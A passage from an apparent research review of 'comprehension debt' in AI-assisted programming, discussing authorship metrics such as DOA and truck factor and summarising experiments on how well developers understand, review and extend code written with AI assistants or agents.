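R is the share of the original familiarity that remains after t days, and s is the strength of the memory. For the 27 developers who had worked on their file on only one day, the median strength was 65, so half the familiarity is gone after about 45 days. The curve did not fit developers who had come back to a file repeatedly, because they remembered it much better.

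In the refund example, a developer merged an agent's fix and could not explain it eight months later. On this curve, a developer who had written the fix by hand in one day and never returned to it would have kept less than 3% of her familiarity. The estimate is rough, since it rests on self-ratings from a few people, but it shows that comparisons between AI and human authors should not assume that the humans remember everything. DOA makes that assumption because its formula has no term for time, so an author who stays away from a file keeps the same score unless someone else changes it.

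### The same score without the understanding

Suppose Amina, who looks after payments at the online shop, creates a file that handles gift vouchers. She writes it by hand and later makes five changes to it. Her colleague Bruno makes two. Counting the creation of the file only under FA, their scores are:

| | FA | DL | AC | DOA | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4.86 | 100% |
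| Bruno | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3.05 | 63% |

Amina counts as the file's only author, which seems right. She had to decide what happens when a voucher is worth more than the order, and when a customer returns something bought with one.

Now suppose that an agent writes the file and the five changes, and Amina merges them under her own name without reading them. Her score is still 4.86. Bruno spends a day reading the whole file before he makes his two changes. He is now the only person who understands it, but his score is still 3.05, too low to count him as an author. Each further change that Amina merges unread adds 0.164 to her score, even though she learns nothing more about the file.

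If the shop had the agent commit under its own name, the metric would assign the 4.86 to the agent and count it as a developer who might leave. Amina would have no score, even if she had studied every line.

Another option is to deduct the AI's share. Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. They first collected files in which developers had linked to ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in the two. Counting only exact matches, the average copy rate was 39%. They then took 24 of the most popular projects on GitHub, picked between 10% and 50% of each developer's files at random, and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. Of the 120 truck factors they recalculated, 86 fell and one rose. The median fall was two developers.

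The individual scores hardly moved. Cury and Avelino used a newer metric, Degree of Expertise, which does take account of time:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 × ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 × FA − 0.28761 × ln(Size) − 0.19421 × ln(1 + NumDays)

Adds is the number of lines the developer added, Size is the length of the file in lines, and NumDays is the number of days since the developer's last commit to it. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the lines added, removing 39% of them lowers the score by only about 0.11, whether the developer added a hundred lines or ten thousand. Removing 90% would lower it by about 0.53. The developer also keeps the bonus for creating the file, whoever wrote its contents.

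The simulation shows how the truck factor responds to the deduction, but it doesn't measure how much the developers knew. It assumes that they learned nothing from the lines they copied, which understates the knowledge of anyone who studied them. It also spreads the copied code evenly over projects that people had mostly written by hand, so it is weak evidence about repositories where agents write nearly everything.

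### Whether authorship still carries any information

The independent researcher Brett Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that authorship metrics cannot be repaired at all for AI-written code. His argument runs as follows:

1. All authorship metrics infer that the person who wrote some code understands it.
2. This used to be a reasonable inference. Code needed a person to write it, and writing it usually forced that person to form a theory of it in Naur's sense, at least for a while.
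3. People can now merge an agent's code after studying it, after skimming it or without opening it, and the record looks the same in each case.
4. The record therefore no longer shows whether they understand the code, and every metric that relies on it fails.
5. Giving different weights to the entries in the record cannot help, because the missing information is not in it.

The fourth step goes too far. Wheeler argues that any authorship score is now compatible with full, partial or no understanding, but he acknowledges that this was already true when people could paste in code they did not understand. A score is informative as long as people with high scores are more likely to understand the code than people with low ones. Suppose that authors could explain 80% of their files when they wrote them by hand, but can explain only 40% now that agents write them, and that other developers can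 explain 10%. The metric would be much worse than before, but an author would still be four times as likely as another developer to be able to explain a file.

The little evidence there is suggests that people know AI-generated code better when they had a part in producing it. In the *Comprehension Gap* experiment, people understood code they had generated with AI better than unfamiliar code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied 33 students who built software with AI agents. The larger the share of the code attributed to a student, the better the student claimed to know it, with a correlation of 0.49. Krüger and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation of 0.55 for human-written code, though the two studies measured different things. The share of the agent's code that students had read correlated less strongly with their claimed knowledge (0.35).

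These figures are imprecise because there were so few students, and those who felt that the code was theirs may have overrated their knowledge of it. They may also have given their own coursework more attention than a busy developer gives the tenth pull request of the day. Wheeler could be nearly right about teams that merge most changes unread, and he cites telemetry showing a sharp rise in merges without review. But he would be right because of those teams' habits, not simply because they use AI.

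His argument about reweighting is stronger. Amina's two histories contain the same commits, so any formula that uses only the commits must give them the same score. Labeling each commit by whether an agent wrote it would distinguish the two histories, but it would not show whether Amina read the agent's changes or merged them without reading them.

However, Wheeler also counts weighting by review depth or by the time a developer spends on the code as mere reweighting, even though these measures add new evidence. Researchers combined such evidence with authorship before coding agents existed. Fritz and colleagues extended DOA with data on which code developers open and edit, and Pilone and colleagues mention a truck factor by Jabrayilzade and colleagues that includes code reviews and time spent in meetings about changes. A record that Bruno spent a day reading the voucher file would be evidence,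 though not proof, that he understood it.

### A prediction about incidents

Wheeler wants to replace authorship with direct evidence of understanding. A developer who understands a system can predict how it will handle an input she has not seen, find where to make a change, distinguish essential from incidental behaviour, and reconstruct the reasons for a design. Researchers have measured these abilities for individuals and small pieces of code, but nobody has yet built a measure that works continuously for a whole team and a whole system. Wheeler does not propose one.

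He predicts that some systems made up largely of AI-generated code will have a healthy truck factor but developers who score badly on a test of understanding. When one of these systems fails in a new way, its developers should take longer to fix it, pass the problem on to others more often, and have more first attempts fail. He expects the test scores, but not the truck factor, to predict these difficulties. If the truck factor predicts them as well as it did before AI, his argument fails.

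Wheeler says nobody can run the experiment until the new measure exists, which seems too pessimistic. A continuous measure would be convenient, but a researcher could question the developers of fifty systems about a sample of modules and compare their answers with the incident records a year later.

A bigger problem is that testing the prediction requires a comparison group of systems that people wrote by hand. The turnover studies count abandoned files and surviving projects, and the Windows study counts faults, so none of them shows how well the truck factor predicted incident handling when people wrote the code. If it was never a good predictor, its failure on AI-written systems would not show that AI was the cause.

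The result could also fall between Wheeler's two outcomes. The truck factor might still predict incidents but less well, which would support the view that authorship now carries less information. Or agents might resolve most of the incidents themselves, in which case neither measure would predict much, because the outcome would depend little on what the developers knew.

### A colleague who leaves, or one who is always on call

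Whether research on turnover applies to AI depends on what kind of colleague an agent resembles. An agent may resemble a colleague who leaves after every task, as a practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggested. If so, a file that an agent wrote counts as abandoned, under the rule that Rigby and colleagues used, as soon as the team merges it.

Comparing agents to departing developers understates the problem in one respect. When a person leaves Avaya or Chrome, colleagues who have worked on the project for years tend to take over the files. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of fixes to code from AI agents, points out that an agent that writes code and then fixes it leaves no such insider behind. The best candidate for that role is whoever reviewed the code. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*,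 proposed choosing reviewers partly to spread knowledge before anyone left. When an agent writes the code, the review may be the only chance to do this.

The timing of the losses also differs. Ordinary turnover causes small losses in most quarters and occasionally a very large one, so a company can prepare for the departure of a few important people. If every AI session counts as a departure, small losses occur daily, and no single one would prompt anyone to arrange a handover.

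In another respect, the comparison with a developer who has left is too harsh, because the agent can come back. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of fixes to an agent's code came from the same agent, while people supplied 89% of the fixes to code written by people. This supports the opposite view, that the voucher file has an owner who never resigns, answers at once and can reread the whole file in seconds.

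But the agent that returns to repair the code does not remember writing it, even though it has the same name. The 69.6% figure shows which tool a team used for the repair, and a team may use the same tool simply because it pays for it. The figure does not show that the agent remembered anything or that the fix suited the design.

A human author on call might not remember much either. After eight months away from a file, she may have to reread it as an agent does, though more slowly. But she was there when the team made its decisions, so she may recall a meeting or know whom to ask.

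An AI author may also become unavailable, because companies retire models. *Who Finishes the Job?* leaves open what happens to a retired model's code. A newer model may well understand that code better than the model that wrote it, so the loss could be small for anything the code itself makes clear. But no model can recover a reason that lies outside the code, such as why the shop limits payment retries. A developer who chose such a limit could still explain it, even if she had never read the file.

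## Experiments on how well people understand code they made with AI

Commit records can only hint at who understands a piece of code. Researchers can test this more directly by having people write a program, with or without AI, and then questioning them about it. They rarely did this before AI, because writing code seemed proof enough of understanding it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig) examined a survey of 95 code comprehension experiments and found none that tested people on their own code. Since late 2025, at least six experiments have compared how well people understand code they wrote with and without AI help.

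### Five kinds of test

The experiments use five kinds of test. The table gives an example of each for the file that handles gift vouchers at the online shop.

| Test | Example | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these two functions is in your file? | Memory for details |
| Explanation | How do the voucher, order and refund code work together? | Skill at putting things into words |
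| Predicting behaviour | What would customers see if you deleted this check? | General knowledge of the programming language |
| Finding planted errors | Somebody has changed four lines. Which ones? | Memory of the original lines, and skill at debugging |
| Extending the code | Let customers use two vouchers on one order. | Quality of the code to start with |

Explaining and extending code come closest to the abilities Naur expected of a programmer. Recall is furthest from them, because a developer can forget a function's name and still understand what it does.

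Finishing the programming task also used to be a fair test, because people could seldom change a program correctly without understanding it. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, point out that success may now show only how good the AI is. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes a method for studying people who use coding agents. After a task, it gives their explanations one score for understanding the solution and another for understanding the process that produced it.

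Whether people can see the code during the test also matters. Working developers can nearly always open the file, so an open-book test is closer to their situation. A closed-book test measures what they remember about the code, which they need to notice that a change will affect code they aren't looking at.

### Own, generated and unseen code

The 35 people in Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's experiment included students, academics and professional developers. The experiment used three short Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each person solved one task by hand and another with a chat assistant, an AI that answers in a chat window and leaves the person to insert the code. They only read the description of the third task.

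The experimenter then planted four errors in each person's two programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Participants also looked for five errors in a ready-made solution to the task they had not done. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They kept the experiment's purpose secret until the end so that nobody would study the code for a test.

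| | Own code | Code generated with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found, allowing for skill, experience and task | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of found errors that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | n/a |

Compared with their own code, people took 28% longer per error in generated code and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. So they knew the generated code much better than code they had not seen, which suggests that people learn a good deal from prompting an assistant and combining its answers. The gap between own and generated code is less certain than the gap between generated and unseen code. The data are compatible with people needing anywhere from 1% to 38% less time per error in their own code than in generated code.

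Memory explains much of the advantage of handwritten code. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that people found about 52% of all planted errors in their own code by remembering the original, but only 27% of those in generated code. They found another 36% in their own code and 53% in generated code by working out what was wrong. Memory helps on this test because someone who remembers typing "less than" will spot a "greater than" without working out why it is wrong.

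The test also took place on the same day as the programming, so the experiment couldn't show how long this advantage lasts. If people forget code as quickly as Krüger and colleagues estimated, much of the advantage would disappear in a few months. It might last longer if people remember why they wrote the code as they did after they have forgotten the code itself.

Oertel and colleagues found that people whose final programs contained more lines from the assistant's answers searched for errors more slowly, as did people who copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both were even slower than the two separate effects would predict. People who rated themselves as good at programming with AI were also slower. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who struggled with programming may have relied on it most.

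Many participants did not notice a difference in how well they understood the two programs. Before the error search, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of both programs the same, 12 gave their own code a higher rating and three gave the generated code a higher rating. People who gave higher ratings found errors faster, so the ratings did carry some information. Ten people admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One participant had stopped as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self". Another said human code was easier to follow and gave the unseen program as an example, although an AI had written it.

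### The time saved and the time lost

These results allow an estimate of whether generating code saves people more time than they lose later. Programming took 24 minutes 41 seconds by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, a saving of 10 minutes 10 seconds. Searching for errors then took 30 seconds longer in generated code, which leaves a net saving of 9 minutes 40 seconds. People would have to lose that extra half-minute about 20 times to cancel out the initial saving.

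This sum leaves out the errors that people missed. With four errors in each program, they missed 0.46 on average in their own code and 0.80 in generated code. That is 0.34 more per program, or about one more for every three programs. If dealing with a missed error later takes m minutes, the sum becomes:

net saving in minutes = 9.7 − 0.34 × m

The time saved disappears if each missed error takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with later. A fault in live software, such as the shop's failed refunds, can easily take longer than that, and other developers who maintain the code may have to spend some of that time. But four errors is a lot for a program this short. With one error per program and the same chance of missing it, the saving would disappear only if a missed error took almost two hours or more.

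The small size of the tasks limits this calculation even more. Each program was a single method, a named block of code that does one job, which people can reread in a minute or two. Participants took only about two minutes longer to search a program they had never seen than to search their own. So even someone who had learned nothing from generating the code would have lost only about two minutes, compared with the ten they had saved. An experiment on programs this small could hardly have found a net loss of time, even if one occurs in large systems.

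### When an agent edits the code

People using a chat assistant still have to decide where the code goes, while a coding agent does this for them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a browser game like tic-tac-toe with a bigger board and two moves per turn. Half of them had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and produced no more than a few generic lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

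The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of agent-written and handwritten code than to one of agents and ordinary chat assistants. The researchers gave the comparison group the restricted chatbot instead of no AI because people in no-AI groups tend to use ChatGPT anyway.

Students who used an agent produced more accurate programs in less time. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, though some questions included snippets.

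| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The averages are about 67% and 84%. The researchers report an effect size (Cohen's d, the gap divided by the typical spread of scores) above 0.80, which is conventionally considered large.

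The biggest gap was in picking out their own snippet, where agent users did little better than guessing. This is also the least worrying gap, because both snippets did the same thing and agent users had typed neither. It is more serious that they often did not know what a piece of their program was for. Yet they predicted the effects of changes as well as chatbot users did, and maintenance depends heavily on that ability. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how their website behaves without understanding its code. Scores of about 75% left room for a difference, so the questions cannot simply have been too easy.

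Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colours for the symbols and a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A statistical model splits it into parts, which are easiest to read as numbers of the 12 requirements that the extended game had to meet:

- Starting from a more accurate program gained agent users about 2.1 requirements.
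- Understanding the program less well cost them about 2.4.
- Everything else gained them about 0.8, which could also be chance.

In total, the students who did not use the chatbot had an advantage of about half a requirement. But when the researchers compared students whose first programs were equally accurate, the chatbot users did better.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the gap in comprehension. Nearly all agent users had accurate first programs, whatever their ability, while the chatbot users with accurate programs were mostly the stronger programmers. Comparing people with equally accurate programs therefore compares agent users of mixed ability with the better chatbot users. The researchers adjusted for ability using a background quiz of 12 multiple-choice questions, which cannot capture all of it. The gap in comprehension does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned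 the agent at random.

The agent users realised they understood their code less well. Most still preferred the agent, and many liked the idea of switching between the two tools.

### Changes to existing programs

Most professional programming means changing an existing system. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, and Copilot halved the time they took to finish the first part of the feature. On questions about the codebase, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

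All the students used Copilot for the second feature, when they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase. As Qiao and colleagues also point out, they should have scored higher the second time, unless they were tired. This suggests that the students may have learned little while using Copilot, even though their scores were similar.

Alakmeh and colleagues gave 21 students a web shop of about 250 files and asked them to build a new way for customers to register. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and the other ten could only search the web. Afterwards the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group scored 59% and the other group 62%. Both groups then had to build a similar login feature with no outside help. Only three students succeeded, one from the ChatGPT group and two from the other.

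The largest of the experiments found a small but clearer loss of understanding. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 people, including 14 professional developers. Each person wrote a new program in one session and changed an existing one in the other. They could use any AI tools in one session and none in the other. An AI model then wrote questions about each person's code, such as where it did something or why they had chosen an approach. People could look at the code while they answered. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

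Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 11), after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. The true loss may be larger, because so many people answered everything correctly without AI that the test could not distinguish good understanding from excellent.

Understanding fell most where AI helped most with the work. Twelve master's students had to write tests for an existing program, some with AI and some without. The median completeness score was 100 out of 100 with AI and 42.5 without. But students who used AI answered an average of 55% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 93% for the others. Undergraduates, whose tasks left them fewer choices, scored 82% with AI and 85% without.

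### Differences in how people use AI

Average scores hide large differences among the people who use AI. The best-known evidence is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 developers did two short exercises with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solutions. Nobody could use AI in the quiz that followed.

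The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports a gap of 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to fix on their own, while those with AI had run into only one.

The quiz in this experiment tested how well participants had learned Trio, not how well they understood the code they had written. A developer who had used Trio for years could have answered every question without seeing that code. The result is therefore mainly evidence about loss of skill, and only indirect evidence about comprehension debt.

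Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles:

| Style | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
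| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The two people with the highest average score worked almost exactly like those who left everything to the AI, except that they then asked questions about the result, which took them four or five minutes longer. Whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it out also made no notable difference. People seem to learn from thinking about the code, which fits Naur's view of programming better than the idea that they understand code by typing it.

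Other experiments found similar patterns. Qiao and colleagues split the students by how well they understood the code after using Copilot. The upper half went from writing code back to looking at it about 11 times, compared with about twice for the lower half. The lower half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the upper half. Among the agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming*, people who approved the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on comprehension. Sending another prompt automatically accepted the edits, and people who did this without reviewing them averaged 62%. People who translated the requirements into technical terms for the agent averaged 74%, compared with 65% for people who copied the requirements into their prompts, though almost everyone copied them at least once.

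People can also read an AI's explanation instead of the code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of people who used AI to understand code, describes participants who read almost nothing but the AI's output. One of them later felt that the wordy explanation had taken longer to read than the code and left out vital information.

The evidence that people can keep their understanding by adopting better habits is weak. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The students who checked each file had also done better on the background quiz than those who accepted edits automatically (71% against 60%), so they may have understood more because they were better programmers. Even they scored lower on comprehension than the average chatbot user, who had to write the code.

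Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into "self-sufficient", "understanding-gated" and "AI-steered" developers, whose average comprehension scores were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.36 out of 1. These categories are partly circular, because the case files used for the sorting included the comprehension results. A good sketch of the system counted as a sign of self-sufficiency or understanding, so the AI-steered group was bound to score worse. Three of that group's eight members did not have access to AI in the first task. The "AI-steered" label describes how dependent on AI these developers already seemed to be, and is not evidence of how AI affected their understanding during the experiment.

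A better experiment would give all participants the same agent and randomly choose which of them must question it about the finished code, but none of the six experiments did this.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | AI tool | People | Task | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat assistant (Qwen3-32B) | 35, mixed | Write single methods | Planted errors | 80% | 88.5% |
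| Balepur and colleagues | Agent (GPT-4.1) | 54 students | Build a small game | Questions from memory, extension | About 67% | About 84% (restricted chatbot) |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Copilot and others | 69, mixed | Write and change small programs | Questions with the code visible | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Qiao and colleagues | Copilot | 15 students | Add features to a website | Questions about the codebase | 48% | 52% |
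| Alakmeh and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 21 students | Add registration to a web shop | Sketch, multiple choice | 59% | 62% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant (GPT-4o) | 52 developers | Exercises with a new library | Quiz on the library | 4.15 of 27 points lower | n/a |

In all six experiments, people scored lower with AI. Two of the differences could be due to chance, but those experiments were too small to rule out a large effect. A rough calculation from the spread of scores in the web shop experiment gives a 95% range for the effect of ChatGPT from 25 percentage points lower to 19 points higher. Balepur and colleagues found a gap of about 17 points with an agent, which is well within this range, so the two results do not contradict each other.

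Some of the variation is probably real. Balepur and colleagues' agent could do nearly the whole job, but only six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished registration, and many of them must have spent a long time working in the code. Agent users also had to answer from memory, whereas participants in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment could look things up. Those participants switched between files more often after using AI (a median of 44 times versus 26), which suggests that they made up for some of what they didn't know by rereading.

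People who use AI also have more code to understand, because they get more done. The agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines and the chatbot users' files 83. As an illustration, suppose the quiz scores were the shares of lines people understood, though they don't measure that. The agent users would then understand 84 lines and not understand 41, while the chatbot users would understand 70 and not understand 13. People can therefore understand more code than they would have without AI and still have more comprehension debt.

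### What the experiments leave untested

All the models named in the table are far weaker than the best coding agents of late 2026. The model that Oertel and colleagues used failed the grading task in all ten of their trial runs, so participants given that task had to find and fix what was wrong. A stronger model would have given them less to fix and probably less to learn from. But it might also have written code closer to what they expected, which would have been easier to understand. The researchers consider both possibilities but can't tell from their results which is correct.

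Most participants in four of the experiments were students, who had no reason to expect to have to maintain what they built. Professional developers may take more care with a system they are responsible for, or less if they are busy. The professionals in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment showed the same tendency as the students, but there were only 14 of them.

Knowing about a test in advance could change the results considerably. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people performed a task better when they could store information outside their heads, but did worse on an unexpected memory test. The harm to memory almost disappeared when people knew about the test, even though they still had to store the information externally. A developer who knows she will be on call for the refund code next month might therefore learn much more from an agent's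 changes than these participants did.

The tasks lasted two hours at most, and the researchers tested people on the same day. Nobody has run an experiment in which people build a system with agents for six months and then have to repair it. AI's net saving of nearly ten minutes might not hold in that case, because regaining lost understanding of a large system takes much longer than rereading one method.

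The experiments also tested people individually, but comprehension debt is a property of a team. An experiment on teams would have to identify the parts of a system that no member understands, which individual averages cannot show. Two developers who each understand 67% of a program might together understand all of it, or there might be a third of it that neither understands.

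## Experiments on reviewing, debugging and extending AI-assisted code

Developers often have to change code they did not write, because the original developer has left, moved to another project or is busy. How difficult this is depends partly on the code itself, and AI assistance may make code easier or harder for a new developer to understand.

### Extending a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Everyone worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. In phase 1, 76 people changed its search to take account of time, 39 with AI and 37 without. The AI users chose their own tools, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor.

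In phase 2, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and changed the search to also account for cost. None of them could use AI, whether or not the first developer had.

| Phase 2 result | Code made with AI | Code made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
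| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

All four differences could be due to chance. The gap in time was 37 minutes, but times varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. One person spent 13 hours on the task, while another thought the actual changes had taken less than five minutes. About half the participants in the two phases did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers mostly relied on these participants' own estimates of how long they took.

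Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely size of an effect and updates it with the data. The next developer needed an estimated 12.6% less time if the first was a habitual AI user, with a 95% range from 45% less to 33% more. The probability that the next developer was faster at all was 76%, but it fell to about 38% under a pessimistic starting assumption, so the data did little to settle the question. The estimated gain in code quality was more certain but small, at 0.10 points (range 0.02 to 0.19). The gain was slightly larger (0.16) when the first developer was advanced in Java rather than a beginner.

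The null result rules out only large effects. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in phase 2 to detect a medium-sized effect, but they got 75. If AI-assisted code really took 38 minutes (22%) longer to extend, the extra time would cost a company a great deal over the years.

In phase 1, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The researchers did not assign AI at random in that phase because they wanted people to work the way they preferred. The AI group contained more Java beginners. After adjusting for skill, the researchers estimated that AI saved habitual users more than half their time (both 55.9% and 59.6% appear in the paper).

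The code differed in some ways despite the similar quality scores. In phase 2, 55% of the people who extended AI-assisted solutions made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the others. But they also simplified such methods more often (20% against 9%). The amount of code may matter more, because a larger codebase takes longer to learn even if every file in it is clean. Four people in the AI group each added over 2,000 lines in phase 1, and one of them added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a ready-made library. Nobody without AI added more than 660.

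The data come from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common, and nobody in phase 1 left the whole task to an agent. Borg works for CodeScene, a code-quality company whose score the experiment used, and three of his co-authors work for a consultancy that sells AI-assisted development. The score could favour the kind of code that CodeScene's customers want, but the completion times don't depend on the score.

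### What the code is like and what its makers know

Everyone in phase 2 of Borg and colleagues' experiment began with no knowledge of the solution they received, so the experiment compared how hard the two kinds of code are for a newcomer to learn and change. It did not test how well the original developers understood their own code. The results are therefore compatible with the experiments in which people understood their own programs less well after using AI.

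Suppose the file that handles gift vouchers at the online shop develops a fault. The table gives invented times for repairing it.

| Who repairs it | Handwritten file | File made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who made it | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| A developer who has never seen it | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Borg and colleagues compared the two figures in the bottom row, the repair times for strangers, and found no clear difference. The comprehension debt appears in the top row, which gives the makers' times. The maker of the handwritten file repairs it three hours faster than a stranger because she already understands it, while the maker of the AI-assisted file is only one hour faster. Using AI would therefore add two hours to each such repair for a team that maintained its own code, but no time for a company that always passed its code to strangers.

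The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment extended their own games, so their results belong in the top row. Agent users started from better programs, but their poorer understanding roughly offset this advantage. Borg and colleagues were themselves worried about cognitive debt and advise companies to track which parts of their code involved little human effort.

### Reviewing changes written by AI

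For many agent-written changes, the reviewer is the only person who might study the code before it goes live. A good experiment on review would plant faults in AI-written changes and count how many the reviewers caught. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment close to this, in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what must be true after a piece of code has run. In a shop's code, for example, an assertion might be that a refund never exceeds the original payment.

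The programmers tended to accept the assertions they saw. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but did much worse with the incorrect ones. Ten other developers thought aloud while doing the task and often compared each part of an assertion with the documentation. This may explain some of the missed errors, because an assertion can match the documentation phrase by phrase and still be wrong about a case that it doesn't mention.

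Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than people who had no explanation. The reported odds ratio for accuracy was 0.58, so someone who judged 70% of assertions correctly with good explanations would judge about 58% correctly with poor ones.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey about scientific programming, found almost no correlation (0.05) between people's confidence in evaluating AI-written code and the number of ways they reported checking it. Their confidence was more strongly correlated with how much they trusted the AI to do the task (0.33).

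People look at code differently if they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

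Participants looked longer at passages that had the label. They spent about five seconds (a third) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. When people read more closely, their eyes make shorter jumps between stopping points, and participants' jumps were just as long with the label as without it.

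Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the reviews realistic but did not count how many of them the reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. It might have been useful, because they cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more faults.

One participant, a game developer, explained why a label can make strange code harder to accept. He would assume a person had a reason for writing it that way, but if an AI had written it, it would just look strange to him. Reviewers can give a human author the benefit of the doubt or ask for the reason, but an agent's code may have no reason that anyone on the team ever considered. Fourteen participants partly compensated for this by reading the prompt in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation.

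Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two repairs for each of four real security flaws (*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 2026). AI models had written both repairs, and both passed the tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Some switched to the supposedly human repair, but most ignored the information.

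Participants preferred repairs that made it clear how they removed the flaw. This preference is sensible if the explanation is right, but the experiment on assertions suggests that a poor explanation can make reviewers too confident. Iannone and colleagues measured which repairs participants preferred, not whether they could detect faults, because neither option was meant to be wrong.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which some reviewers of code with planted faults started from an AI-written review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked and helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found, save them time or make them more confident.

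All these experiments ensure that somebody reads the code, but Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review. The experiments also reveal little about how much people learn from reviewing. Khojah and colleagues did not test this, and Iannone and colleagues only asked participants to rate their own understanding. A reviewer who learns how the code works reduces the team's comprehension debt even if they miss a fault, whereas spotting a misspelt name without learning anything else does not reduce it.

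### Finding the cause of a failure

Unlike a reviewer, who looks for faults that may not exist, a developer with a failing program knows there is a fault and has to find its cause. For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers about how they do this. They define troubleshooting as building a mental model of what caused some unexpected behaviour, whereas debugging also includes the repair.

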